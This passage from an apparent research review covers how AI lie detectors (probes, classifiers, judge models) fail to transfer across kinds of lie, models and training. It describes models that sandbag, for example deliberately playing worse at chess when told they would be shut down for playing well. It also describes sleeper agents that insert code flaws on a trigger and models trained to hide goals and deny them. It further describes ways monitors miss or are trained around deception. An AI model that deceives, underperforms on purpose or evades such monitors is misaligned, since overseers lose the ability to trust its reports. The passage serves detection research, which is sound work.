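Luikham offers two possible reasons for the asymmetry. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect the stronger traces of instructed deception. The judge's labels were also noisier, which may have kept the probe from relying on details of the setting. A simpler possibility is that the spontaneous data contained no instruction to deceive, so the probe could not use one as a shortcut. Each explanation, if correct, is another reason to include uninstructed lies in the training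 data.

### Context and content

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes the deception in instruction pairs as context-defined, because only the system prompt makes the reply deceptive. In content-defined deception, the two replies are given in the same situation but use different words.

Five types of probe for Llama 3.1 8B were trained on instruction pairs made from 306 true facts, and three of them ranked unseen pairs perfectly. The best probe scored 0.992 on AI Liar, a set of 54 context-defined examples, but no probe scored above 0.706 on Roleplaying, a set of 742 content-defined examples.

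The contrast is suggestive, but the two test sets also differ in their scenarios, and the model was small. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe for the 70B model scored 0.964 on Roleplaying after training on similar pairs, so a probe trained on context-defined examples can sometimes detect content-defined ones. Bajwa and Poesio think the difference in model size is a plausible explanation.

### Matching the probe to the lie

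Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which training choices matter most. They varied the instruction pair, the factual statements used as replies, the tokens and the layer. They scored each probe on 150 examples from three deception datasets, then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

The instruction pair explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%, leaving 23.6% unexplained. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

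Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive and depend little on the content of the reply. That may be right, but the percentages depend on how much each factor varied. Their prompts ranged from white lies to forged evidence, while the replies were all short factual statements. A probe that picks up the particular wording of the instruction could produce the same result.

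They then looked for the best instruction pair. Sixteen pairs each targeted one type of deception, such as evasion or concealment, and others rephrased the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. The tests used ten datasets of Gemma's own replies. The baseline, which used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original prompts, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across all datasets, and choosing the best of the 16 targeted probes for each dataset gave 0.797.

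The gains varied widely, as these five datasets show:

| Test data | Baseline AUROC | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lies about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The average of 0.797 is the highest this set of probes could reach, because the researchers ran all 16 on each dataset and kept the best score. A developer facing a new kind of lie has no labels to choose the best probe with. The highest of several scores also tends to be partly luck. AI Liar has 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples, so the AUROC of a useless probe would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.08. The best of 16 independent useless probes would average about 0.64. Luck would have raised the actual average less than this, because the probes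 were correlated and most of the datasets were larger.

Luck does not explain all of the gain. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on one half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. But this check uses labelled lies from the same dataset. Even the probe that scored 0.721 was selected using labelled examples from three of the ten test sets.

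They also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types to test whether knowing the type in advance would be enough. The matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 datasets and was among the top three on eight. It scored 0.999 on evasion and 0.989 on forgery. Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that developers who know the type in advance can reach the ceiling. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because prompts in the new datasets told the model which deception to commit, much as the training prompts did, and on some types many other probes also scored highly.

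### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

Detectors other than probes also fail. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models on lies the models had produced themselves, to test whether more realistic data would help.

The dataset contains about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, collected in 12 settings that gave models a reason to lie. In some settings, the model contradicted a known fact to protect an employer, or agreed with a user's mistaken opinion. In a chess setting, the model was told in the system prompt that it would be shut down if it played too well. Another setting tested whether models described their reasoning honestly. Earlier examples taught the model to choose the starred answer to a multiple-choice question. When the star then marked a wrong answer, the model chose it and justified the choice without mentioning the star.

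They first labelled the replies by comparing them with neutral answers, as in MASK. They then had GPT-5 review the candidate lies with the full background information, which changed about 25% of the labels.

Fine-tuning Gemma 3 models on half the types of lie raised their AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above what the models achieved with a prompt alone, and further training did not close the gap between the two halves.

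Classifiers trained on one type of lie failed to generalise to other types, and training on several types together did not improve detection of new ones. Most of the improvement from adding training examples came within the first 400. Transfer was best between similar tasks. Training on cases where the model denied being able to draw with text characters helped classifiers detect deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

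Larger models often did better with prompting alone than smaller models did with fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, reached 0.98–0.99 with simple prompts. Models of every size recognised lies better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked "Did you lie?". The comparison between fine-tuning and prompting is partly a comparison of model sizes. Hopkins and colleagues could not tell whether fine-tuning would help Qwen3-235B, because it had so little room to improve.

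Prompted models can also fail on new data. In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI took part in a lie-detection contest that used models from three families, including versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. The contest's baseline judge, a small prompted model, had a mean AUROC of 0.961 on one validation set but 0.556 on the other. EleutherAI raised the second figure to 0.885 by having the judge write its own answer to the question, break the reply it was judging into separate claims and check each one.

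Part of a judge's advantage comes from predicting which questions other models are likely to answer correctly. EleutherAI demonstrated this with 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and half of which it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, which denied knowing the answer. Three judges still separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether a judge could itself answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82. This method needs no examples of lies, so it can't overfit to a training distribution of them. But it doesn't help when the lie hides information that only the suspect model has.

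### General and specific truth directions

Different kinds of lie may share features even when probes transfer poorly between them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked for common features in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They built datasets of true and false claims about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the other four.

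The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of deception. In sycophantic lying, the model abandoned its answer to a science question after a self-described expert preferred another. In "expectation-inverted" lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then violates the user's expectation, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies and false ones as honest. A probe for literal truth should misclassify nearly all of these statements and score close to 0, so a score near 0.5 suggests the probes picked up a mixture of truth and something else.

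A probe trained on all the domains together performed about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. The activations therefore contain a direction that works across all the domains, even though training on a single domain does not find it. To separate general directions from domain-specific ones, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains, then repeatedly removed the latest probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe. The first general direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After they removed the general directions, there were still directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the rest.

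A single-domain probe can mix both types of direction, and the mixture determines how well it transfers. For probes with weight vectors a and b, and test activations with covariance matrix Σ, Ying and colleagues measured similarity as

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the weight vectors. However, it cannot predict performance on an unseen kind of lie, because finding b requires labelled examples of that kind of lie.

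A developer would want invariance training to find the general direction. But the joint probe was trained on every domain, so its success does not show that it would work on a new one. Hopkins and colleagues tested their classifiers on new domains and saw no benefit from more varied training data. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible, but warn that a new type of deception may still escape detection.

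### When scores invert

Several studies have found reversed rankings like the one in Jayabahu's test, with an AUROC well below 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues' baseline scored 0.374 on lies about known facts, and Ying and colleagues' probe for expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary truth datasets. EleutherAI tested five probes on a wide collection of data, and each probe had a statistically significant reversal on at least one dataset outside its training distribution.

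Much of the reversal in Ying and colleagues' case comes from the definition of a lie, since true statements count as lies in one dataset and as honest in the others. The Boeing example suggests a different cause, which is that the probe reacts to a conflict between the reply and the role. Honest spokespeople would then score higher than lying ones.

A developer can correct an inverted detector by reversing its scores, but needs labelled examples from the new environment to tell that it is inverted. Averaging can also hide inversions, because a probe that scores 0.9 on one kind of lie and 0.1 on another has a mean of 0.5, which looks like no signal.

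### New topics and conversation formats

Detectors often still work when the topic of the lies changes. *Rift* trained a probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on lies about another, such as science. All six combinations gave an AUROC of 1.000. But the prompts shared a template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. The paper leaves testing on a different format of lie to future work.

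Changing the conversation's format can be more damaging. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, put 5,202 true and false statements into conversations with two 8-billion-parameter models. Their probes used the activations at the last token of the input. Probes trained on bare statements worked well on short conversations that ended with the statement. But both these probes and probes trained on the short conversations did poorly when small talk followed the statement.

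Adding a fixed closing question about whether the conversation contained lies greatly improved transfer to longer conversations. A question about the number of letters also helped, but less. Standardising the end of the prompt was therefore useful in itself, and prompting the model about truthfulness helped further.

### Hallucinations, harmful requests and high stakes

Detectors of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements that the model may believe) have similar problems. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested a leading method on a dataset with three tasks: answering questions, summarising text and turning structured data into prose. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its replies on the structured-data task, compared with 52% and 46% on the other two.

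A rule that flagged every structured-data reply and no others had an AUROC of 0.71. The leading method scored 0.73 or 0.75, depending on the version. An ordinary probe trained on the activations scored 0.80 but fell to 0.51 on a different question-answering dataset, and a random forest fell from 0.70 to 0.50. The structured data came in a distinctive computer format, and a probe could identify that task perfectly from the activations. The detectors could therefore have used the task as a shortcut, but this does not prove that each of them did.

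Detectors of harmful requests have done better in at least one test. Fomin's probe for malicious prompts still had an AUROC of 0.912 on datasets left out of training, even though it had learned a shortcut.

Probes that detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice, reached a similar level. McKenzie and colleagues trained them in 2025 on synthetic pairs of low- and high-stakes situations. Bajwa and Poesio report that these probes had a mean AUROC of 0.887 on an 8B-parameter model, 0.913 on a 27B model and 0.916 on a 70B model. Bajwa and Poesio's own probes, trained on the same data for an 8B model, did worse. The one that did best on real conversations between people and an AI assistant scored 0.774 on them, down from 0.993 on familiar data.

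Harmful intent and high stakes are usually visible in the text of the request, whereas a lie depends on what the model believes. This may explain why deception probes transfer less reliably. The high-stakes probes could also have transferred better because GPT-4o both wrote their training pairs and labelled the conversations in Bajwa and Poesio's test.

### Why transfer fails

The target data usually contain enough information to separate lies from honest replies. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes directly on each of the ten test sets, and the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of them. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found that retraining on sandbagging data raised AUROC from 0.606 to 0.869. But a probe trained on the target data can use shortcuts specific to that dataset, so a high score does not prove that the activations contain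 a general signal of deception.

If detectors rely on surface cues, changing the format of a lie should make them less accurate even when the false statement stays the same. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens found such a drop, though one reason may be that information about an earlier lie no longer reaches the last token. Goyal and colleagues' result with larger training sets also fits this explanation, because more examples of one kind of lie make it easier for a detector to learn features specific to that kind. Hopkins and colleagues also favour this explanation because their classifiers transferred between two settings in which models claimed to be less able than they were. But those settings may also involve the same kind of deception, which could explain the transfer instead.

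**Several kinds of deception.** Models may represent different kinds of lie differently. In Ying and colleagues' sycophancy data, the model agrees with the user in both the honest and the deceptive example of each pair, and the question and user biography are the same. A probe therefore cannot separate the two by detecting agreement, but probes for other kinds of truth still failed on these data. They did better on Llama models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants. For the 70B model, AUROC was 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after it, which suggests that chat training moved sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods in the activations. However, the 16 types of deception in Natarajan and colleagues' study did not produce 16 distinct probes. The probes for six of them, including evasion, forgery and white lies, gave scores with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97.

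Invariance training such as IRM can help with surface cues that vary between datasets, but if the kinds of lie have few features in common, several specialised probes might work better than one invariant detector.

**Wrong labels.** If a quarter of the labels in a balanced test set were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.75, close to the best score that Hopkins and colleagues saw on new lies. But random errors of that size would also have limited the score on familiar lies, where their classifiers reached 0.95. GPT-5 changed 25% of the labels, but those changes were corrections, so that figure does not measure the errors that remained.

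Systematic labelling errors are harder to rule out. A model that chooses an answer because it is marked with a star may have no access to that reason, so its explanation would be a mistake, not a lie. Some classifiers failed to flag such cases even after training on them. In the sycophancy data, a model may change its answer because the claimed expert's opinion changed what it represents as true. A truth probe that detects nothing false in the new answer would then be right, and its AUROC of 0.55 would be due to wrong labels.

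## Tests on other models and on models trained to deceive

Developers often release new models and keep training existing ones, so a lie detector will eventually be used on a model other than the one it was built for. Researchers have tested this in three ways: refitting the same kind of detector on each new model, moving a finished detector from one model to another, and keeping a detector fixed while training its model further. Refitting requires labelled lies from each model, so it shows only that the method works on other models. The other two approaches test whether an existing detector keeps working.

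### The same detectors on 31 models

Cooney and colleagues refitted detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They compared four designs:

- The Apollo probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations as it answers whether it has just lied. In its training data, the system prompt told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The user asked which country a famous city was in.
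- The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions.
- The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and reply but not the system prompt, which might contain an order to lie.

Cooney and colleagues' test set, Varied Deception, has about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. Each question appears once with a prompt that encourages honesty and once with a prompt that encourages lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. There are 64 prompts of each kind. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Half of the lying prompts also included an instruction to stand by the lie if challenged, so follow-up questions are less revealing.

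All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The Spearman correlation between balanced accuracy and a model's score on an index of general capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. This correlation compares rankings, and a value of 1 would mean that lies were always easier to detect in the more capable of two models. The table gives the median balanced accuracy for the models at each end of the index.

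| Detector | Ten models scoring below 20 | Eleven models scoring above 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Judge | 0.90 | 0.98 |

There were large exceptions. The Did-You-Lie probe reached only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, which had the highest capability score. Part of the judge's improvement probably comes from having more text to read. The judge scored 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which answers without writing out its reasoning, and 0.87 on Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning but has a slightly lower capability score.

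The trend for the probes also has more than one possible explanation. Capable models may represent honesty more clearly, or they may follow instructions to lie more consistently, which would make the labels more accurate.

### Sleeper agents

Instructed lies stand in for a case that worries auditors more, that of a model whose training has given it something to hide. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears. One of them wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

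The simplest probe needed only two training texts, both asking "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two texts gave a direction, and the probe scored each new prompt by the position of its activations along that direction. Before the model had written any code, this score separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training.

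Such a simple probe worked because the difference was very prominent in these models. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. In the middle layers, activations for coding prompts varied mainly by whether the trigger was present. The researchers suggested that their method of inserting the trigger might have made the difference so prominent. They left open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have a comparable feature.

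### Thirteen models with something to hide

A model trained to deny a habit may have learned the denial as a reflex, without believing that it has the habit. In that case, a detector that does not flag the denial as deceptive is correct. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

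Many of these organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which reports unreliably on its own behaviour even without special training. When asked about four hidden behaviours it did not have, such as inventing citations, it falsely reported having them on 17.5–20% of the questions. Two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new organisms on those two Qwen models, covering seven types of secret. One type assumes that the user is a woman, another assumes that the user is a man, and both tailor their advice accordingly. A third deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. The others invent citations about AI safety, promote themselves, steer users away from harming animals, or give Anthropic researchers uncritical praise. All of them deny the behaviour when asked.

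To make an organism, the team wrote a system prompt describing the secret and had the model answer about 2,000 questions with that prompt in place. GPT-5.5 lightly edited the transcripts, and the team then fine-tuned the model on them without the system prompt. The finished organism mentions the secret in its reasoning but denies it in its reply.

The team discarded any reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But the training transcripts had included reasoning, so an organism might have learned only to recite the belief when it reasons. To check for this, the team also gave the organisms unfamiliar tasks that required the belief without asking about it. In one, the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about being pleased with a trip to the bakery, and the ending of the French adjective depends on the speaker's gender.

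The gender organisms acted on their trained belief in 60% of such tasks on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. An earlier organism from Liars' Bench did so in 49%. Even a model that fully held the belief would not reach 100%, because many tasks had acceptable answers that did not depend on the user's gender. On 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

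**Detection results.** The test mixed questions about each organism's secret with similar questions that the organism had no reason to lie about. For example, the gender organisms had to say whether they knew the user's gender, and whether they knew the user's age or hair colour. A detector therefore couldn't succeed by flagging every denial. The table compares median results on prompted lies and on lies instilled by training.

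| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did best on the organisms, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82.

The team refitted both probes and the classifier on each organism, so outdated weights cannot explain the drop. But the detectors still learned from instructed lies, and they generalised poorly to lies that came from training.

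The size of the drop depends on the baseline. On the two Qwen models before the secret training, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 and 0.88 on prompted lies, and the unrelated-questions classifier scored 0.76 and 0.80. Measured against those scores, the probe's drop is larger than the table suggests and the classifier's is smaller.

The failure is partly due to the thresholds, which the team set on ordinary harmless chats. The two probes have the same median AUROC, so the Did-You-Lie probe's lead in balanced accuracy comes largely from a better-placed threshold. Resetting the thresholds would bring only a limited improvement. If scores for lies and honest replies are normally distributed with the same spread, the best threshold at an AUROC of 0.75 gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.68.

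The judge had an advantage because the team kept only replies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge read that same reasoning. This selection removed many of the lies the judge would have been most likely to miss. Training had also taught the organisms to state their secrets in their reasoning, which a model that became deceptive in some other way might not do. The score of 0.82 shows that a judge can use revealing reasoning when it exists, but it doesn't measure how often such reasoning would exist in practice.

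The organisms differed from the trivia test in both the subject of the lie and how the model came to tell it. To separate the two, the team gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompts used to create the gender organisms, but did not fine-tune it. This was the prompted control.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.51 | 0.65–0.70 |
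| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.85 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Judge | 0.86–0.90 | 0.96 |

The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier failed even without fine-tuning, so they apparently cannot detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe worked well when the secret came from a prompt and much worse when it came from training, which suggests that fine-tuning caused the drop.

The effect of fine-tuning is less clear. It may have changed how the model represents its lie. But the prompted version had an instruction in its prompt to deny the secret, and the probe may have picked up a trace of that instruction, which the trained version didn't have. The control also covered only one type of secret.

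### Stronger probes on the same organisms

Later probes did considerably better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used probes that can combine information from several layers and tokens, and a much larger collection of lies. They tested the probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one of their own, again refitting the probe for each one.

AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the maths organism. The median was 0.908, well above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.75, although the two studies did not use exactly the same replies. The input to these probes did not include the reasoning, but the test again included only lies that a monitor had detected from it.

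A much simpler method did equally well on these organisms. The team asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Without any training, this had a median AUROC of 0.913. An organism that denies its secret may still give "no" a higher probability when it has lied than when it has not.

The weak result on the maths organism has two possible explanations. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working, but that the organism may not have believed it had the secret at that point in the conversation. In support, they found that AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. But such an example also makes the denial contradict something earlier in the transcript, as most of the lies in the probe's training data did. AUROC may therefore have risen only because the test had become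 more like the training data.

Their own model organism shows how much context can matter. It was trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and to behave like the original model with customers on a free plan. One line in the system prompt told it which plan the customer was on. With business customers, the probe separated false denials of the goal from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. With free customers, the same denials looked honest to the probe, which flagged only 2% of them at a 2% false positive rate.

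Hollinsworth and colleagues count the denials to free customers as true because the goal is inactive in those conversations, so by their account the probe made no error. But even with a perfect lie detector, an auditor who tested only the free plan would have learned nothing about the goal.

The team also tested models developed in China, which often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions. Their false statements on these questions did not come from a researcher's experiment. On 90 such questions, all the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. However, the test was easier than real monitoring because it included only answers that an AI judge had rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful.

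### Moving a detector between models

A developer who has no labelled lies from a new model might want to reuse a detector built for an old one. This requires a shared representation of the two models' activations. One way to get this is to describe each text by how similar its activations are to those of a fixed list of other texts, called anchors.

*Rift* used 48 neutral prompts as anchors. Let h(x) be the activations for text x at a given relative depth in the model, and let a₁ to a₄₈ be the anchors. The new code for x is the list

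cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a₄₈))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Each model computes its own h, but every model produces 48 numbers, and the tenth number always measures similarity to the same tenth prompt. If one model's activations were simply a rotated copy of another's, their codes would be identical. Real models match less exactly, and the method works only if the similarities that matter for lying are alike in both.

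The study trained a logistic regression on these codes for one model and applied it unchanged to another. The three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, came from different families. Across the six pairings of training and test model, AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. When the style of lie also changed, from role-play to a bluffing game or the reverse, the mean was 0.821.

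This result is limited because the largest model had only 3.8 billion parameters and each model lied about at most 24 simple facts. The models also lied only when instructed to, so the probe may have detected the instruction to deceive rather than the lying itself.

The lying prompts were also longer than the honest ones. When neutral filler made the lengths equal, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, and the AUROC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 dropped from 0.96 to almost 0. The detectors could have been relying on length, but the filler itself could also have caused the drop, because it affected Phi-3's activations unusually strongly.

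Larger experiments with anchors support the general method, though not for detecting lies. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, combined the activations from every layer so that they didn't have to match layers between models. Their probes predicted answers to trivia questions, whether a reply was unsafe and whether a maths solution would be correct. Probes moved to another model kept, on average, 85% to 99% of their AUROC above chance, depending on the task. Ordinary probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were no better than guessing, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activations.

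Some transferred probes failed completely, which is not visible in the averages. On GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred probe predicted whether maths solutions were correct with an AUROC of only 0.52, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. The model's activations therefore contained information about correctness, but the transferred probe's rule did not fit them. A developer without labelled examples from the new model would have no direct way to notice the failure. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses when they measured the share of cases the probes caught at a 10% false positive rate instead of AUROC.

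Anchors could also help with invariance training, because they provide the shared inputs IRM needs to treat each model as an environment. Neither anchor study tested this, because both trained each probe on a single model.

Training a detector on replies from several models also introduces a new shortcut. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested sandbagging detectors that classify replies using a numerical summary of the text. The detectors caught 89% of deceptive replies when the test mixed several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive replies came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. Training data from several models would therefore need both honest and deceptive replies from each one.

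### A fixed detector after further training

After fine-tuning a model, a developer can run the old probe on it without recoding anything. Most tests of whether the old probe still works involve harmful requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on base models in four families kept similar accuracy on instruction-tuned versions and on versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

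The direction that best separated the two classes had often changed, but the angle between the old and new directions poorly predicted whether the old probe still worked. Testing the probe directly was more informative. The thresholds needed resetting for each new dataset.

Other results are less favourable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a test by Das and Fioretto in which probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy at most layers when applied to the model's instruction-tuned version. In the paper's own experiments, fine-tuning shifted the probes' error rates at a fixed threshold, and safety training shifted them more than the same amount of general training.

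Anchors may reduce the problem. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse requests, their anchor-based safety probes held up better than ordinary probes. There is less evidence about lies, because both studies of the models trained to keep secrets refitted their detectors, so they did not measure how well a detector would work without refitting.

*Avoiding AI Deception* found that using a lie detector's output as a signal in further training can make a model more honest or leave it telling lies that the detector misses. A detector used this way may therefore become less informative as a monitor.

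## Experiments that try to make lie detectors transfer

Most attempts to improve transfer change either the examples a detector trains on or the features it reads. Researchers have hardly tried invariance training, which changes the training objective, on lies. Methods also differ in whether they use target data, meaning examples of the new kind the detector will have to handle. This difference matters because a developer facing an unknown kind of lie would have no labelled target data, and perhaps no target data at all.

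### Training on several styles

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data but did far worse under eight changes of style. According to a third-party summary of the paper, the styles included pirate talk, Shakespearean English and sarcasm, and the mean AUROC over all eight was 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485 for the 27B model.

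If each test compared honest and deceptive replies in the same style, the styles must have changed the difference between the activations for honest and deceptive replies along the probe's direction, and resetting the threshold could not fix that.

Adding other styles to the training data did fix the failure. On both the 4B and the 27B model, the new probes had mean AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not been trained on. Kumar concludes that the original probes failed because their training data were too narrow, and that the larger model's apparent fragility had the same cause.

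The gain needed no labels from the unseen styles and no invariance penalty. However, the new styles did not include new kinds of lie. Kumar's probes also transferred poorly between deception datasets, and the choice of layer did not explain the failure. The style experiment doesn't show that more varied wording would improve transfer between those datasets.

### Telling truth from obedience

When a model is told to state a fact, it obeys by telling the truth, so a probe can learn to detect obedience instead of truth. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by instructing the model to answer simple sums in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer appeared as "(13)", which broke the formatting rule, and a wrong answer as "[11]", which followed it.

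Their main dataset contains 8,916 replies from three models. Each model answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The team counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said, even if the character would have believed it.

In these conversations, the system prompt reveals the label because every false reply follows a persona prompt and every true reply follows the ordinary one. The team therefore ran a second test in which both replies followed the persona prompt. In that test, the true reply was the unlikely one and also went against the prompt.

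They trained their own probe on simple true and false statements about cities, translations and chemical symbols. The training data was split equally between three formats. In two of them, the user asked for a fact and the reply was a true or false statement, affirmative in one format and negated in the other. In the third, the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. The training set included both answers, labelled by whether they were true.

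Obedience therefore agrees with truth in two formats and disagrees in the third, so it is right for only two thirds of the training examples. Relying on it instead of a feature that is always right would not lower the loss in ordinary training (ERM). As in the earlier coloured-digit example, training on one environment that reverses the shortcut can give much of the benefit of an invariance penalty.

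The table compares this probe with others that von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt on Llama 3.3 70B. All figures are AUROCs.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, including forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Facts without forced wrong answers | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pairs (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
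| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, true and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |

Every older probe in the table ranked answers mostly by obedience in the formatting test. The new probe's perfect score on that test was expected, because its training data targeted that confusion. Its gain with the shared persona prompt, from 0.885 to 0.976, is better evidence of transfer, because the training data contained no personas. Part of that gain may come from the chemical symbols, which the older set of facts did not include.

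The new probe scored at least 0.900 on the persona data for all three models. It used no labels from those data, but the team designed it after seeing how the other probes failed. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of further confounders they have not identified.

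The definition of a lie also affects what counts as success. Natarajan and colleagues counted it as an error when a probe flagged harmless fiction, whereas here a good probe should flag a fictional character's false statements. The tests cover falsehoods about well-known facts, so they don't show whether the probe would detect a false account of the model's own actions or goals.

### Pairs that hold content fixed

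Instruction pairs are an intervention in the causal sense, because only the instruction changes and the reply's content therefore cannot predict the label. If the activations are roughly a sum of separate parts,

activations = content + intent to deceive + other effects of the instruction

then subtracting the honest version from the deceptive one cancels the content. The other effects of the instruction remain, including traces of its wording, because the intervention changed those too.

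*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses pairs that differ only in the user's message, in response to evidence that the choice of system prompt accounts for most of a probe's performance. Varying the user's message instead of the system prompt changes which traces the probe can pick up, but some trace of the user's message will still predict the label.

DolusChat has the opposite design and pairs each prompt with two replies. The label therefore can't be predicted from the prompt, which may be why the DolusChat probe did almost as well with the shared persona prompt as with the original ones. But the two replies differ in content, in how likely the model was to write them, and in whether they follow the prompt. The formatting test exposed this last difference.

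A follow-up question allows a more thorough design. In much of FIBS, the training set that Hollinsworth and colleagues built, an honest or deceptive reply comes first, then a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", then a yes or a no. The label depends on whether this final answer is true:

| First reply | Final answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
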